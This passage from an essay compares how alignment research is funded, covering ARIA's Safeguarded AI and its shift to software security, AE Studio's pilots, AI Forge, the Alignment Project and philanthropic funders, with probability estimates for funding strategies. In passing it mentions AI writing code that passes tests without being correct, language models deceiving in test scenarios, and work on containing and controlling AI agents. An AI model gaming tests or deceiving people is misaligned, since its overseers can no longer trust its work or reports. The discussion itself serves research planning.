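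Suppose a team promises to verify one widely used library, which is ambitious with the models available at the time. If a new model can do most of the work six months later, the funder has to ask what the team is adding. The eight-week cycle limits this problem of milestones that general progress can meet, because the team can choose a harder target almost immediately. With a fixed two-year milestone, the team might spend another year and a half on work that is no longer worth £3 million.

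Better models do not necessarily make ARIA's projects redundant. The models in the 2025 benchmark were given specifications. ARIA's teams also have to write the specification, decide which attacks matter and produce complete components that organisations will install. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor expects more advanced AI to remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification. Public money is probably better spent on the remaining barriers than on proofs that the next models could produce.

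To choose targets well, ARIA needs to know what AI can do without its help. It is paying for some of this information by funding Metron, a set of tests of how well AI models reason formally about code and where they fail. Galois, a software verification company, is developing the tests. A manager could run each new model on tests like these before approving the next target. The results would serve as a baseline for the whole programme, and no team's funding would depend on them.

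### A quick stop or a drift away from alignment

Supporters of the ARPA model can cite Safeguarded AI as a case where the manager's discretion worked. A funder that followed its published plan would have interviewed applicants in November 2025 and perhaps paid one of them until the end of 2027. The winner could have met its milestones largely because AI in general had improved. Dalrymple noticed the problem before ARIA had committed the money, and his superiors backed him immediately. A committee with fixed rules would probably have taken longer to respond.

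The speed itself saved less than it seems to have, because Dalrymple already expected to choose no winner and the rules allowed him to. Outsiders also cannot easily check his forecast. The METR results he cited measured software tasks, but the award would also have paid for AI that could help model grids and train controllers for them. The 2025 benchmark partly supports his forecast for software verification, since ordinary models already succeeded on most of the Dafny tasks, but it is not evidence that AI companies will soon provide the rest of what the award would have funded by default.

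The less favourable reading is that the programme drifted towards work that a proof checker can score. In 2024 its distinctive aim was to use AI that might be dangerous without having to trust it, and to persuade the world to do the same. The 2026 plan is mainly about protecting software from attackers. The hardest part of the original plan was describing the world formally, and this is easier for software than for any other possible application. ARIA cites this as an advantage, arguing that the ways to attack a system purely through code are limited and can in principle be fully described. Dalrymple also said he preferred information technology partly because results come back faster there.

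ARIA reasonably answers that the threat is urgent. In its call, it notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. If AI can find such flaws easily, protecting software may reduce more harm in the next few years than a verified supply chain would. Dalrymple added that a proof checker gives good feedback because it is much harder for AI to cheat. An AI can write code that passes a set of tests without being correct, but a proof has to cover every case.

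The claim that the programme drifted is also too strong for parts of it. Proof checking was central from the start, and the programme never funded a broad range of alignment research. The theory teams have much the same goals as in 2024 and are still trying to build a language for very different kinds of systems and uncertainty. Some of the new security work, including the project on containing AI agents, bears directly on controlling AI.

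The programme's purpose has changed more than its methods. Ammann's plan uses AI to write proofs without requiring anyone to trust it blindly, but she acknowledges that its usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. One of her open questions is whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". In 2024 ARIA wanted a method that would work even if models did not remain steerable. It now partly assumes that other people's alignment methods will keep working, and monitors whether they do.

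The same discretion allowed both the quick stop and the change of purpose. A manager who can cancel an award after a few conversations can also replace a difficult aim with one that is easier to test, and both decisions may look sensible at the time. ARIA could have made the two easier to tell apart by stating in 2024 which part of its aim it would keep regardless of what happened to the methods, similar to what Lakatos called the hard core of a research programme. If that part had been the safe use of AI that nobody can trust, ARIA would have had to explain in May 2026 how verified firewalls contributed to it, or admit that it had given up the aim.

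## Short pilots and open grants as alternatives

Safeguarded AI tied its whole budget to one manager's plan. Other funders of alignment research in 2025 and 2026 spread their money over many smaller awards, so a change in one forecast could not undo most of the work. These funders differ in how much they give a team before seeing results, what the team must show to get more, who judges it, and what the researchers lose if they fail.

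### AICRAFT's two-week pilots

The smallest first award came from AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded project run by AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment researchers. AE Studio hypothesized that researchers in the field have more ideas than engineering time to test them, so it offered to lend them engineers. It planned to choose six researchers in spring 2026 and spend two weeks testing an idea from each. Each researcher would give about four hours for a $1,000 stipend, and AE Studio's engineers would put in at least 60. The company would then recommend promising pilots to DARPA for another three months.

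A researcher loses almost nothing if a pilot fails, because nobody's salary depends on it. Applicants therefore have little reason to prefer safe ideas, and AE Studio asked for risky ideas that had no other outlet. Manso's advice to tolerate early failure is easy to follow when the first stage is this small.

A reader of the announcement asked who would judge the proposals and by what criteria. The reader pointed out that a funder who wants more reliable versions of today's language models will choose differently from one who wants to align superhuman AI programmers, or to find a new kind of AI that is easier to align. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio replied that the company was evaluating the proposals itself. He wanted ideas with a large potential benefit that would probably go untested otherwise, but hesitated "to say anything too concrete" because AE Studio hoped for many types of proposal.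 He did not say in his replies who would decide whether to expand the programme, which the reader had also asked.

Vague criteria make sense for deciding whom to admit, but they cause trouble two weeks later, when somebody has to compare six pilots with different aims and decide which deserves three more months. AE Studio also chooses the ideas, runs the experiments and recommends which to extend, and it hopes that good results will persuade the government to spend much more on alignment. Having an outside judge recommend which pilots to extend would cost little.

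AE Studio does not appear to have published results from the six pilots, but it has announced another government-funded programme of six two-week sprints, again with the chance of longer funding. This time, according to Vaiana, each proposal must try to answer one of six open questions that AE Studio has set. That should make the sprints easier to compare, but it also excludes ideas that fit none of the questions.

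Six pilots may also be too few to include a good idea. If one idea in ten is good, there is only a 47% chance that any of the six is good. More often than not, the best-looking pilot would be the best of six bad ones, so the funder should be willing to extend none of them.

### What two weeks can show

A pilot this short is most informative when the test already exists. Wen and colleagues' AI agents could make rapid progress because a computer scored every attempt. Even then, the results may not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding. A pilot that used only the original chat data would have suggested about twice the benefit the method had on coding. To check for this, the manager could reserve the second week for a task that the team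 did not choose.

Two weeks may also be enough to find out whether a surprising effect exists. AE Studio trained language models to have similar internal activity whether a sentence was about the model itself or somebody else, and the models then deceived less often in test scenarios. When a critic asked how this compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Vaiana answered that the early work was meant to show whether the method worked and deserved further study, and that the team should probably make the comparison later. The project was not an AICRAFT pilot, but its question was roughly the right size for one. The comparison with a simpler method, which research on sparse autoencoders lacked for too long, could then be the first milestone of the extension.

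A negative result is harder to interpret when engineers write the code. If they spend 60 hours on a method and it does not work, the idea may be wrong or the code may be poor, and a researcher who gives four hours has little time to find out which. Researchers may also miss what writing the code would have taught them about their idea. AICRAFT suits a researcher who can already state a hypothesis and the result that would support it. Jack Lindsey's project on the "assistant" character took a month or two to reach its first testable question, so it would have had no results to show.

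The baseline for testing the hypothesis behind AICRAFT is also changing. Engineering time may well have been scarce when AE Studio designed the project, but AI agents like those of Wen and colleagues can now supply some of it cheaply, so AE Studio would have to compare its engineers with such agents.

### AI Forge and its changing questions

AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes a much larger first award. It funds university research projects called Project Ventures. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from June, gives each project an expected cost of $750,000 to $3 million or more and an expected length of up to a year. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform. Teams estimate their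 computing costs separately.

Most of the judging comes before the award. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle, on one of the programme's challenges. A Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners, who demonstrate their results to the same council after 12 months. The public documents describe no go/no-go decision during the year and no numerical target. But the full solicitation may contain milestones. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, sends it only to universities that have joined the programme's forum.

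Each university can submit only one abstract, so it has to hold its own competition first. Administrators who want to win may well put forward an established group with a clear plan, in which case some of the riskier ideas never reach the council.

DARPA reviewed Tether's teams at short intervals, whereas in AI Forge it now revisits the challenges every six months. The programme had fifteen challenges in three areas in June 2026. After the first revision, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine in four areas for the second cycle. The question of how to verify scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts moved from interpretability to the new area, AI assurance. A separate challenge on common metrics for resisting attack is no longer listed by name.

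Revising the questions keeps new projects from working on problems that general progress has already solved. It is less helpful to a team that has already started, because a 12-month project will usually outlast the list it came from, and the team may finish good work on a question the funder has since dropped. Rejected teams can revise their ideas and apply again if they fit the current challenges. A successful team that needs a second year may have to do the same, since the public documents mention no follow-on stage.

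DARPA intends to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Other people can use these, so the criterion resembles ARIA's interest in whether teams build on one another's work. The first cycle has closed to applications, but GovSignals lists no active Project Ventures or published outcomes yet.

### Sixty grants from the Alignment Project

The UK's Alignment Project funds a wider range of research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The Institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection, and fewer than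 one applicant in thirteen got a grant.

OpenAI says individual grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million. The £27 million fund also has to pay for a further round, so the first 60 grants probably average less than £450,000. None of the public announcements states whether payments depend on milestones. The execution plans that applicants wrote with the Institute could easily include milestones, so outsiders can't be sure that these grants are ungated.

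Two of the projects show why one rule for all 60 would work badly. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. They are studying, among other things, whether a change to part of the model speeds up training, and a funder could set a deadline and a numerical target for that. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. After a year, reviewers could judge whether their framework was original and coherent, but could hardly judge whether it was 50% complete.

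OpenAI gives another reason to fund such different projects, which is that research that does not depend on today's main methods becomes especially valuable if those methods turn out not to work on much more capable systems. Strict gates would suit this research poorly, because an approach meant as insurance against the failure of current methods may look worse than those methods on every current test.

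Independent judges are hard to find in so small a field. The non-profit LawZero received one of the grants, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is listed as an expert adviser to The Alignment Project. The advisers guide the fund's direction, and nothing suggests that Bengio assessed LawZero's proposal. A funder with stage gates would face this problem at every review instead of only once.

### Renewal at philanthropic funders

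Philanthropic funders can be more patient than agencies, but they do not necessarily fund the research that most needs patience. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million in grants, typically between $50,000 and $5 million each. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked for only 300 words at the first step and aimed to decide within about two months. For larger grants, it wanted further discussion of its biggest doubts.

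The funder acknowledged in its call that preparadigmatic research in any field often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques, yet it expected single projects to last typically six months to two years. It also set a high bar for conceptual research on risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and admitted that its 21 research areas favoured topics its evaluators already knew. An agent-foundations project would therefore have been more likely to be rejected at the application stage than at any later gate.

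The call sets no terms for renewal. A team that needs a third year has to persuade the funder again, without having agreed in advance what would count as enough progress. This gives the team more freedom than a milestone would, but also less warning. Howard Hughes investigators, by contrast, knew when their review would come and that failing it would not end their funding immediately.

The Foresight Institute, another non-profit funder, comes closer to stage gates. Its *Request for Proposals*, for work on automating research and forecasting, states that the institute may pay longer or larger grants in instalments, with later payments depending on progress. All grantees report briefly on how they have used the money and on their progress against agreed milestones. A small philanthropic funder can thus use a mild version of the ARPA model without programme managers who direct the research.

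Foresight Institute's AI safety grants also favour quick results. Its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) gives priority to projects that have concrete milestones and can achieve something before human-level AI arrives, which the institute expects soon. Rejected applicants can try again within months because there are four deadlines a year, but most get no personal feedback, so they may not know what to change.

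| Programme | First award | What a team needs for more money | Who judges | What failure costs the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICRAFT | Two weeks of engineering and a $1,000 stipend | A promising pilot | AE Studio, which recommends pilots to DARPA | About four hours |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million for 12 months in the first cycle | Apparently a new application | The Governing Council | Pay for students and staff after the year ends |
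| The Alignment Project | Typically £50,000 to £1 million | No public rule | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Any further support |
| Open Philanthropy | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | No terms in the 2025 call | Its own grant evaluators | Any further support |
| Foresight Institute | Whatever the applicant can justify | Progress, if it pays in instalments | The institute | Later instalments |

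### Three ways to spend £3 million

Suppose a funder has £3 million, one idea in ten is good, and nobody can tell in advance which. The funder could offer the whole sum to one project, with a stage gate after the first £1 million. It could give ten teams £300,000 each and leave them alone. Or it could run thirty pilots at £20,000 each, then give £800,000 to each of the three that look best.

AE Studio argues for trying many neglected approaches because each may have only a small chance of mattering. The chance of including at least one good idea rises quickly, from 10% with one project to 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. But the funder continues only three of the pilots, so it also has to recognise which ideas are good.

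In the earlier calculation, the strong review passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, while the weak review passes 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. If the funder picks three pilots at random from those that pass the strong review, the chance that at least one is good is about 86%. With the weak review the chance is 37%, compared with 65% for ten grants made without review. The pilots are better than the grants only if good ideas pass the review more than about 3.8 times as often as bad ones.

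The best choice also depends on how much it costs to prove a good idea. The table shows the chance that the funder ends up with at least one proven idea.

| Cost of proving a good idea | One gated project | Ten grants | Pilots, strong review | Pilots, weak review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | 10% | 65% | 86% | 37% |
| £800,000 | 10% | 0% | 86% | 37% |
| £3 million | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the single project ignore mistakes at its gate. In the last row, these mistakes would reduce the 10% to 9% with the strong review and 6% with the weak one. But the strong review would stop 82% of such projects after the first £1 million, leaving £2 million from each for something else.

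A funder who backs a single large project learns the most about one idea, including problems that appear only at scale. But if the idea fails, the funder has learned almost nothing about the alternatives. Funding one large project makes sense mainly when no smaller version would be informative.

Ten grants let the funder see how different approaches develop when researchers can change direction without asking permission. But the funder will learn about dead ends late, and cannot move money from a stuck team to one that has found something. If a promising result needs another £500,000, the funder will have no budget left for it.

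Thirty pilots quickly show which ideas produce an effect on existing tests, and they let the funder concentrate its money afterwards, but they are likely to miss good ideas that develop slowly. Suppose a third of the good ideas have nothing to show after two weeks, so even the strong review passes only 10% of them, the same rate as for bad ideas. The funder then has about a 6% chance of continuing a good slow idea after thirty pilots, compared with a 29% chance of funding one with ten grants. Most good ideas in agent foundations are probably slow, because a useful definition and a useless one may look alike for years.

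Even ten grants may not give slow ideas enough time. Each £300,000 grant would pay a small team for perhaps a year or two, and the Howard Hughes investigators took longer than that to pull ahead. The funder could instead give five teams £600,000 each, which would last about twice as long, but the chance of including a good idea would fall from 65% to 41%.
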